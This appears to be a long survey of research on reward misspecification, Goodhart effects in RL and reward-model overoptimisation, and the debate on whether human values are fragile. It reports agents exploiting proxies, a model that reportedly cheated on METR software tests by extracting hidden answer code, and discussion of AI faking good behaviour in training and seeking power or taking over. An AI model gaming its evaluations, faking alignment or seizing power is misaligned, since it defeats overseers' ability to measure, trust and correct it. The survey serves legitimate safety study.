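Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine proxies by hand for simulations of road traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They kept each proxy fixed while they increased the AI's capability, mainly by making its neural network 100 to 10,000 times larger.

| Simulation | How the proxy differs from true value | Did true value fall as the network grew? |
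|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a junction | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
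| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces the cost of treatment | Yes, gradually |

One of the four proxies with wrong weights failed this test, compared with four of the other five. That fits the theory that wrong weights tend to do less damage than omissions. But when Pan and colleagues trained the AI for longer, true value also fell under the Riverraid proxy, which has wrong weights, and nine handmade examples can't establish a failure rate.

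The sudden drops occurred when a more capable AI found a different strategy. In the traffic simulation, AIs with small networks let their cars merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. AIs with networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp instead, as Laidlaw and colleagues' AI did. Testing only the smaller networks would have given little warning of this change.

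One proxy was harmless even though it looked very different from the true value. In the game Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, whereas the true value was the game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points anyway.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether the failures came only from proxies that were far from the true value. Using 30 runs each time, they calculated the correlation between proxy and true value before 1% of the training was complete and again when the AI's proxy score was at its highest. The correlation was lower the second time but usually still high, and true value fell under several proxies with a clearly positive correlation. Proxies with very high correlations caused no drop, and the largest drop came with a negative correlation. So closeness helped,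 but a positive correlation was not enough to prevent a drop.

Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between average speed and short commuting times under the AI's own driving. In a similar simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation between the two under normal human driving. The choice of reference distribution can therefore change even the sign of the correlation.

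Pan and colleagues tested three detectors meant to catch such failures by measuring how differently a new AI acts from an older, trusted one. Each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

### The angle between two rewards

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) varied how close the proxy reward was to the true reward across thousands of small random worlds. They treated each reward function as a vector, with one number for each action in each situation. After removing the parts of each reward that don't affect which policy is better, they measured closeness by the angle between the two vectors. At zero degrees, the two rewards rank all policies identically. At 90 degrees they are unrelated, and at 180 degrees they rank the policies in opposite orders.

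For each world, the team drew two random reward functions and used one as the true reward. They made ten proxies by mixing increasing amounts of the other into it, which put each proxy at a larger angle from the true reward than the last. The AI optimised each proxy under rising pressure. The team measured the loss as the fall in true value from its peak to its level at full pressure, on a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1.

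True value rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases. This figure depends on how the researchers sampled the worlds and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real tasks. It also counts only falls from a peak, so a proxy that raised true value halfway to the best possible level and left it there would not count as a failure.

Closer proxies did better. In a separate set of random worlds, a smaller angle was associated with a smaller fall and a later peak. But the angle accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the size of the fall and 12% in the position of the peak. The number of situations in the world made no significant difference.

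### Why true value rises and then falls

Karwowski and colleagues explain the pattern geometrically. If we plot how often an AI could take each action in each situation, the possible combinations form a shape with flat sides, because an AI that does more of one thing must do less of another. While the AI's behaviour is inside this shape, it can change in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true reward fastest, the true reward also rises. Once the behaviour reaches a side, it can only keep raising the proxy by moving along that side, which may lower the true reward.

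A two-dimensional example shows how much a small change in the angle can matter. Suppose an AI does two activities in amounts x and y, and people value only y. The second activity takes twice as long as the first, so x + 2y can't exceed 2. The AI starts by doing neither and always changes its behaviour in the direction that raises its proxy fastest. The table gives the correlation for each proxy, assuming x and y vary independently and equally.

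| Angle | Correlation | True value when time runs out | Final true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 27° | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 26° | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1 |

All four proxies work well until the AI runs out of time. It then gives up one activity for the other. Which one it gives up depends on whether the angle is above or below about 26.6 degrees, and this determines whether it keeps the whole benefit or loses everything. Real tasks have many more limits, so an AI may change direction many times, with a new risk each time.

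The same geometry gives a rule for stopping early. Suppose that developers know the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. They should stop before the first step for which:

gain in proxy / distance moved < sin(θ) × length of the proxy vector

Here the distance moved measures how much the AI changes how often it takes each action. The left side is large when the step points almost straight along the proxy and small when the AI is sliding along a side at a steep angle to the proxy. If θ plus the angle between the step and the proxy exceeds 90 degrees, the step would lower some reward that is consistent with what the developers know.

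Suppose the developers in the example know the exact angle. With the proxies at 45, 27 and 26 degrees, the rule stops the AI when time runs out. At 27 degrees, stopping keeps a true value of 0.80 that would otherwise have fallen to zero. At 26 degrees, stopping loses the last 0.20, which the AI would have gained by continuing. The rule stops the AI in both cases because it has to prevent a fall in any possible true reward within the angle. At 10 degrees, every such reward would still rise after time runs out, so the rule lets the AI continue to the best outcome.

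Tests on the random worlds showed the same tradeoff. The rule prevented every fall from a peak, but it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the type of world. The reduction was smaller at small angles, so a closer proxy also means losing less reward to caution. The rule needs a correct upper limit on the angle, and if developers set the limit too low, the AI may do as badly as it would have without the rule.

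### Language models and a gold standard

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this question in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), scored pairs of answers, and they labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised against each proxy by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher.

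The team measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. Two simple curves fitted the average gold score, which started at zero:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation lowers it. The team chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

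Gao and colleagues suggest that regressional Goodhart mainly lowers α, while extremal Goodhart is mostly responsible for β. If errors were normally distributed and independent, the gold score would never fall, so its decline is evidence that real reward models have worse errors than the simplest theory assumes.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. If the curves hold that far, the whole benefit is much easier to lose with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. The KL divergence for best-of-n is about log(n) − 1, so if the gold score peaked at 1,000 answers, it would take about 50 billion answers to lose the whole benefit. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to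 the number of training steps, so training for about 2.7 times the best number of steps could be enough.

Closer proxies withstood more optimisation. As the reward models grew, β fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on unseen comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whether their accuracy comes from size or data. If that is right, an ordinary accuracy test predicts robustness, at least for proxies trained in the same way on the same kind of answers.

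The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because its answers were better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In the traffic simulation, by contrast, only the larger networks exploited the proxy. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes and note that neither model was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

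A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. Its effect was similar to stopping training early, though the team warns that this result may depend on the training settings. Collecting new judgements during training should help more. If developers retrain the reward model k times over the same total distance d, the formula predicts an extra gain of β × d × log(k), so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. The team didn't test this prediction.

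*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. It used how often GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers as the gold standard. These methods can therefore over-optimise even without an explicit proxy.

### How much data supports how much optimisation?

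Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence, the gain in true value grows roughly in proportion to:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Two separate limits produce this formula in their theoretical model, where the true values of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Moving a policy by K nats can't raise its average true value by more than σ√(2K). The data set another limit, because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers. Even someone who knew exactly which of these was best could do no better than pick it, and the best of N normal draws is at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. If a share p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt,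 the limit is:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

If p is 1%, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 4.2 standard deviations, and there is no point in optimising beyond about 8.7 nats. Ten times as much data raises the limit by only 12%, to 4.7 standard deviations.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. They report that it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, and fitted better than formulas in which the gain grows in proportion to M or its square root. The formula fitted results from both best-of-n and a method that gradually shifts probability towards high scores.

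These results suggest that developers can get a closer proxy by using more data, but that each further improvement takes much more data than the last. They don't show that this must always be so. The theory assumes that judging one answer reveals nothing about similar ones, much like the model that Marklund and colleagues used to count the bits a safe proxy needs. Real reward models generalise, and a good fit over one range of data doesn't establish why the returns diminish.

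### Does a more accurate reward model train a better AI?

Most benchmarks for reward models measure accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the leading reward models of the time, those with higher scores on RewardBench, then the standard test, tended to produce worse language models when used for training. If closeness to human values reduces harm, the more accurate reward models should have produced better language models.

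Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the gaps between them. A reward model that scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 can be as accurate as one that scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, yet it gives the AI much less reason to change. They prove that the time needed to raise true value by a set amount grows at least in proportion to:

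1 / (variance of the scores)^(1/3)

Here the variance is over the answers that the AI is likely to give. If this variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum training time is 10 times longer. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow.

The team tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They also made a version of the gold model that compressed its scores without changing their order. The table shows three of the five trained models, the compressed version and the gold model, with all scores put on a common scale.

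| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the AI's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the AI's own answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on the dataset | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold model, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised true value much more slowly than less accurate models did. For roughly the first two passes through the training data, one of the trained proxies did better than the gold model. After one pass, the variance of a reward model's scores predicted the gain in true value well, with a Pearson coefficient of 0.83, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the AI's own answers. The negative sign means little, because the team compared only a handful of reward models and had built one of them to be accurate but slow.

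This result concerns how quickly true value rises, and a reward model that raises it slowly does no harm. Razin and colleagues found that, with longer training, true value levelled off sooner under the trained proxies and could fall. More accurate reward models also reached the same true value with less KL divergence. In best-of-n selection, where only the order of the scores matters, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

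The table also shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. The reward model trained only on the dataset is clearly more accurate on the dataset than the one trained on the AI's own answers, but less accurate on the answers the AI actually gives. Reward models with this pattern of accuracy worked poorly for training and tended to cause Goodhart failures.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison with *RewardBench 2*, a harder test in which a reward model usually has to find the one correct answer among four. They used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to questions on mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects. Models that scored higher on the test tended to pick better answers, with a Pearson coefficient of 0.87.

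Reinforcement learning gave a less orderly result, and above a modest level, extra accuracy in the reward model made little visible difference. The team trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models and averaged its scores over nine tasks. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the test all raised the language model's average score from 54.1 to roughly 60.

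However, some reward models with top scores on the test barely helped. They had started from a different base model than the language model they were used to train, or had learned from a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training, and they advise developers to copy the recipe of a leading reward model instead of using the model itself.

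Both parts of the comparison involve mild optimisation. Choosing the best of 16 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 1.8 nats. For reinforcement learning, the team reported the best version of the AI from each set of training runs, so the results don't show any later fall in quality. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence of how much good a proxy can do when optimisation stops at the right time than of how much harm it does when optimisation continues.

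### Cheating by a current agent

Current AI agents work on long tasks with automatic scoring, and the score is a proxy for doing the task as intended. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The tests were meant to estimate the model's time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model completes half the time. When METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, the estimate was 11.3 hours. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a range of uncertainty from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting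 them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The episode shows that a capable agent can make a score almost meaningless by finding ways to score well without doing the task as intended, though it doesn't compare closer and more distant proxies.

### What such experiments can't show

The gold model in the language-model experiments is itself a proxy. Gao and colleagues list the answers that a small reward model picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" It chose "A sponge" from 10 answers, and the gold model scored that at 0.48. It chose an answer about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles from 30,000. The gold model scored this one higher, at 0.55, so it counts as an improvement in the experiment, though most people would surely prefer the sponge.

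Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results leave out the gap between the gold model's judgements and what people want. They also mention a case where people misjudged, in which a robot hand learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. Proxy and gold models may share mistakes, because they often have similar designs and training data. An AI that exploits a shared mistake appears to improve, so these experiments could make close proxies look safer than they are. Laidlaw and colleagues saw a version of this when, with enough optimisation, the AI exploited the larger reward model they had used as the true value.

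Simulated worlds avoid this difficulty, since their true reward is exact by definition. But they contain few ways for things to go wrong beyond those the designers put in, though an AI sometimes finds another by accident. In Riverraid, for example, some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting. An AI in a traffic simulation can't deceive its operators or prevent them from changing the proxy, so the simulation can't show whether a closer proxy would make an AI less likely to do either.

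Extreme optimisation is harder still to study. The strongest selection Gao and colleagues tested was choosing the best of 60,000 answers, but in the heavy-tailed example with a correlation of 0.995, large errors dominate only when selection reaches about 1 in 180,000. Larger samples would help, but the most serious predictions concern AI systems that are far more capable than their operators and free to act in the world. Testing those predictions would be unsafe because, if they were right, the test would cause the predicted disaster.

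Researchers would then have to rely on models. *Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?* (Kovařík, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) considers the hypothesis that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. The paper takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true, but sets out conditions that a formal model must meet to be useful for evaluating the arguments for it. Each condition seems to make the model considerably more complex, so a model simple enough to analyse may leave out the features that would create the danger. The paper concludes that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger even if it exists. Evidence of safety has the same problem, since a proxy may perform well in a simple model only because the model leaves out the ways it could fail.

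## Why do researchers disagree about how fragile human values are?

Researchers cannot test what an AI with nearly human values would do with unlimited power, so some reason from mathematics and others from how AI systems behave today or how people treat one another. They reach very different conclusions, partly because they make different assumptions about how hard the AI will optimise and how good a future has to be to be acceptable.

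### The argument for fragility

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in reliable detail. He has no objection to a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures we couldn't understand. But he thinks even that future will come about only if someone values it and works towards it. His argument has four main premises:

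1. Human value has many parts, and no simple rule generates them all.
2. Some parts are essential, so a future that lacks any one of them is worth almost nothing.
3. A mind that lacks an essential part has no reason to acquire it.
4. A powerful AI will optimise so hard for its own goals that nothing they omit will survive.

*Complexity of value* (Yudkowsky, 2016) supports the first premise with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake. The list includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty, none of which seems to reduce to the others. Yudkowsky contrasts this with reasoning about facts. Humans evolved to find fruit trees and avoid snakes, but could also discover general relativity because a few principles of good reasoning cover all three. He thinks ethics has no such small set of principles, so an AI that answers many moral questions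 well may still fail on an unfamiliar one.

He supports the second premise with two more cases besides the mind without boredom. One mind wants the feelings of love and discovery but doesn't care whether it has really found or discovered anything. Another makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them. He isn't sure the second case is possible, and he accepts that many other losses would do less damage.

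As for the third premise, some people expect any intelligent mind to dislike repetition. Yudkowsky replies that human boredom is a product of how we evolved. He argues that most optimisers would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best option they had found.

More broadly, he expects the value an AI creates to fall rapidly as the code specifying its values mutates. If 1,000 bytes of code exactly specified worthwhile happiness, an AI with only 950 of those bytes might create 0% of the possible value instead of 95%. An Alignment Forum entry, also called *Complexity of value*, compares this to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

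Whether this is right depends on how the AI stores the information. One wrong digit can make a phone number useless, and one error can ruin a compressed file. But an uncompressed photo with 5% of its pixels wrong is still easy to recognise. Yudkowsky's 1,000 bytes are more like the phone number, because he assumes they can't be compressed much further. A neural network that learned human values from millions of examples might be more like the photo, since it could store plenty of overlapping information about the same values.

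In the original essay, Yudkowsky gives little direct argument for the fourth premise. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, reconstructs the missing step from extremal Goodhart. If an extreme optimiser searches so far beyond familiar outcomes that the proxy no longer correlates with true value at all, the outcome with the highest proxy score is no better, on average, than one picked at random. A random arrangement of the matter in the universe is worth almost nothing, so the AI's chosen future would be too. That would be only a lost benefit relative to random matter, but active harm on an enormous scale relative to the world today.

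Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because someone would still have to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. The theorems of Cross and colleagues don't provide that explanation, since they prove that disastrous proxies exist but not that training tends to produce them.

### Are learned values close enough?

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole component of human value, so they are little evidence about the effects of smaller errors. (An x-risk, or existential risk, threatens humanity's survival or long-term future.) By the same reasoning, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose looks wrong. A programmer writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. But AI image generators that learn from photographs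 almost never leave out the nose. If AI systems learn values as well as they learn faces, Grace thinks it plausible that they would carry out her values better than she does.

She adds that people may learn many of their own values from examples. An AI's errors might then be no larger than the differences between people's values, and more data should reduce those errors.

Grace also asks what a slightly wrong but disastrous goal would look like. One example is the proxy that treated friendship and fun as interchangeable, because optimising it removed all the fun. But an AI that had seen enough tradeoffs between friendship and fun would probably learn that people need both.

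The comparison with faces also leaves out optimisation. An image generator produces faces typical of its training data. An optimiser would search all possible images for the one that a learned face detector scored highest, and that image might not look like a face at all. The analogy therefore supports Grace if AI systems mostly act in ways that resemble their training examples, but much less if they search hard for extreme outcomes.

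Grace acknowledges that an AI's values could also end up far from the target. Training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to share people's values until it is free to pursue its own. Its own values could be almost anything, even if the training signal were only slightly wrong.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply that either existing work addresses Grace's objections or a slightly different version of the argument for existential risk from AI avoids them. They think current alignment techniques are probably not enough to prevent an existential catastrophe.

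### Would other people's values be good enough?

Grace points out that people would probably still disagree about values after careful thought, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how they reflected. Human values are therefore a region rather than a single point, and putting an AI with values inside that region in charge would be no worse, on average, than putting some other human in charge.

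Carlsmith uses the same observation to test the argument for fragility. The argument from extremal Goodhart applies however small the difference between two sets of values, so it should apply between people as well. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repetition of the best possible experience, or with bliss inside an experience machine. By Yudkowsky's standards, a future optimised for their values would lose almost all its worth.

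Another example is the difference between classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. They agree about many everyday choices. With unlimited power, however, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree about exactly which pleasure is best, and each might see little value in the other's universe.

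Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the "strong and convenient" hypothesis that people would agree about values if they thought for long enough. Yudkowsky's own view of ethics makes this hypothesis harder to defend, because he thinks that reality corrects mistaken beliefs but doesn't correct goals in the same way. People who start with different values could therefore think carefully and still disagree widely.

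Taken to its extreme, the argument would lead each of us to distrust everyone else with the future, and even our own later selves, since reading a book or falling in love might change our values slightly. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion and thinks a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips.

If he is right, the general argument is too strong, because it gives the wrong answer about humans. But this doesn't show that AI systems are close enough to human values. People have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, which AI systems lack. And no human has ever had unlimited power over the future, so our confidence in other people rests on how they behave with far less power.

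### Does an agent search for its own errors?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, doubts that strong optimisation turns every imperfect goal into a disaster. His brother presumably cares about him imperfectly, yet Turner expects that his own future would be good if his brother became a superintelligent dictator. If the claim were true, either his brother's concern would have to be perfect or Turner would have to be wrong about that future, and he thinks it more likely that the claim is false.

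His explanation is about how agents make choices. Goodhart's Curse affects an agent that rates a trillion plans and carries out the highest-rated one. Someone who cares about his brother and knows that this method is unreliable has a reason not to use it. He would also avoid any change to himself that he could foresee would lead him to harm his brother.

Turner imagines Yudkowsky replying that evolution spent many generations shaping people's concern for their relatives, and that humans don't search hard enough to find the worst errors. Turner answers that evolution explains where this concern came from but not why it works. It still works in a modern world very different from the one it evolved in. He has since called his presentation of the argument somewhat confused.

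The argument is most convincing for an agent that cares about someone else's values and knows it understands them imperfectly. It is much weaker for an AI whose own goal is wrong. An AI that didn't value novelty wouldn't see endless repetition as a mistake, so it would have no reason to avoid planning methods that led to it.

Training can also find errors that the AI isn't looking for, as it did when AIs in the traffic simulations learned to block motorway ramps.

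### Does an AI need values fit for unlimited power?

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts a version of the fragility claim, that an AI optimising extremely hard for long-term goals that aren't exactly right will produce a roughly worthless result. But he denies that developers need to build such an AI. Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote the essay, wants systems that follow instructions safely and don't resist shutdown or seize power.

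For this purpose, an AI's attitude to its own actions matters more than its idea of a perfect future. It has to refuse every chance to go rogue, but its reasons needn't resemble human ones, which leaves more room for error. Carlsmith compares such an AI to an image classifier that is reliable enough for real use even though carefully altered pictures can fool it. Similarly, the AI only has to behave safely in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

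Carlsmith is most hopeful about AI systems of intermediate ability, which could help researchers make the next generation safe. He thinks that current systems' good behaviour carries over fairly well to new situations, and that people should learn from it as well as from the bad incidents. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests, which is a reason for caution, although cheating on a software task is very different from seizing power.

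Carlsmith also lists several ways his approach could fail. An AI with some long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its scruples don't quite rule out, or it might fake good behaviour during training. Developers can't test beforehand how an AI will behave the first time it could really take over, and strange motives make that behaviour harder to predict. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives to turn down power, and wants to move quickly to a safer arrangement.

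Carlsmith is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. As he understands their view, they agree that an AI that accepts correction is a better near-term aim than one with perfect values, but expect that attempts to build one will also fail.

Grace doubts that the market will favour relentless optimisers. A robot could tidy a house by following a huge number of simple rules, without trying to find strange new ways to make it tidy. If relentless optimisers often have harmful side effects, customers also have a reason to buy something else. She concedes that the market would still produce more goal-directed AI than is good for society, because some of the harm would fall on people other than the customers.

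*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* suggests that much depends on how superintelligence arises. An AI that rapidly rewrites itself will probably become a relentless optimiser. If many less coherent systems build their successors over a longer period, the demand for trust and reliability may shape those successors more.

### When does slight misalignment lead to a takeover?

A slightly wrong goal does much less harm if it never leads an AI to take power from people. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) examines the claim that such a goal would lead an AI to take power. Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different agents will seek power because it is useful for many different goals.

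Thorstad replies that agents have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but it wouldn't follow that it would overthrow humanity. He describes two more serious kinds of misalignment that could lead to this:

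- Catastrophic underweighting: the AI gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people.
- Rapid swamping: the AI values another goal so strongly that achievable amounts of it outweigh that harm.

But a tiny error can also swamp an AI's other values if its effects keep adding up. Suppose an AI gives one extra cup of green tea a trillionth of the weight it gives to leaving people in control. It wouldn't take over for a billion cups. But if every cup counts equally, and a takeover would produce more than a trillion extra cups, the tea outweighs human control. If the value of tea levelled off well below the value of human control, no amount of tea would be enough. So the green-tea example is reassuring only if the value the AI places on tea is limited in this way.

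Thorstad also argues that language models understand morality well enough to avoid the crude mistakes that many examples describe. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

This shows that the model knew the right answer, but it is weaker evidence of what a powerful AI would do. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI that gives surprisingly good moral answers might only have learned what makes its programmers trust it. Still, Thorstad's main conclusion is only that leading arguments don't establish that AI systems will seek catastrophic amounts of power, which leaves open that some will.

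### Would a very small amount of kindness be enough?

An AI that took over might still spare people if it cared about them a little. Soares and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano debated this in the comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*.

Christiano defines kindness as the share of an agent's resources that it would spend on helping weaker beings get what they want. He thinks humans would spend far more than a millionth. He understands Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He finds it strange to be so confident that AI systems will be a million times less kind than the only highly intelligent species we have observed.

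A small share of an AI's resources could be enough for people to survive, because the AI might control so much. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so an AI that controlled only the Sun could leave the Earth all its current sunlight by giving up a billionth of that output. A trillionth wouldn't be enough for this, although it would still be about 20 times as much power as humanity uses today. Christiano thinks that at a trillionth, people might survive only as stored copies of their brains, but that at a billionth they needn't die at all.

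Soares agrees that a trillionth of an AI's resources, used in exactly the right way, could well give people an enjoyable future. But he thinks most ways of caring about people's preferences would turn out badly. An AI might grant everyone's wishes literally, and only the most careful people would survive. It would also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up.

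Soares doubts that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same money could help the fish develop into beings who understood friendship. A slightly different project that seems better can easily outweigh a small concern for existing creatures.

Christiano replies that when decent people see that others dislike their help, they try something else. Respecting people's autonomy could protect them without the AI having to work out what they would want after ideal reflection. The exchange changed Soares's view a little, and he came to think there was at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that a misaligned AI would keep people alive and change them to suit its own preferences. Christiano is not especially optimistic either, and puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

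Christiano's definition also assumes that a kind AI would divide its resources. Suppose an AI gives weight w to people's interests and 1 − w to its own projects, and has to choose the share of resources, h, that people get. Two simple goals lead to very different choices:

| What the AI maximises | Share that people get |
|---|---|
| w ln h + (1 − w) ln(1 − h) | Exactly w |
| wh + (1 − w)(1 − h) | Nothing, if w is below one half |

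A tiny weight therefore saves people only if the first small share given to them counts for much more than later additions. *On the fragility of values* similarly argues that an AI maximising human values plus something else would still create a good world if providing for people took very little away from the other goal.

A commenter on Soares's essay argues that if an AI's values might include a trillionth part of kindness, they might also include a trillionth part of something worse, such as enjoying an enemy's suffering. Christiano answers that he was only disputing the claim that AI systems would be completely indifferent. He thinks an AI could well care about people in ways that conflict with what they want. Small weights can therefore produce near misses as well as kindness, so people might survive without having good lives.

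### How much value does a nearly right future keep?

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider how good the future would be if we survive. They use "eutopia" for a future close to the best we could achieve, and they think we are further from achieving one than from ensuring our survival.

They suggest that the value of the future may be the product of many factors, which would make great futures rare, even among those with a high average score across the factors. The table shows how much of the best possible value remains when each factor is scored from 0 to 1.

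| Number of factors | Every factor at 0.99 | Every factor at 0.9 | One factor at 0, the rest at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 59% | 0% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 0% |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5% | 0% |

In this model, Yudkowsky could be right that losing one part destroys everything, and Grace could also be right that a slight shortfall does little harm. But many slight shortfalls add up. The scores also describe the future, not the AI's goal, and strong optimisation can turn a small mistake in the goal into a large shortfall in one factor.

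If a future's value is the product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of getting at least half the best possible value is 15% with two factors and about 1 in 1,300 with five. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that multiplying positive factors leaves out futures worse than nothing, which could easily occur.

In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "easygoing" if many different futures come close to the best, and "fussy" if few do. On a linear view, twice the resources can produce twice the value, as they do for a utilitarian who adds up everyone's happiness, while on a bounded view, value approaches a ceiling as resources grow.

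Suppose g measures the amount of good in a future, and the best future has a g of 10,000. A future's value is g on the linear view and g/(g + 1) on the bounded view.

| Amount of good (g) | Share of the best on the linear view | Share of the best on the bounded view |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 50% |

The linear view is fussy because a future that uses resources a hundred times less well loses 99% of the possible value. The bounded view is easygoing, but it may not be if harms are unbounded. In the row where g is 100, the good contributes 0.99 points, so a single unit of harm, counted in full, would more than cancel it. After comparing bounded and unbounded views, Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views seem to be fussy.

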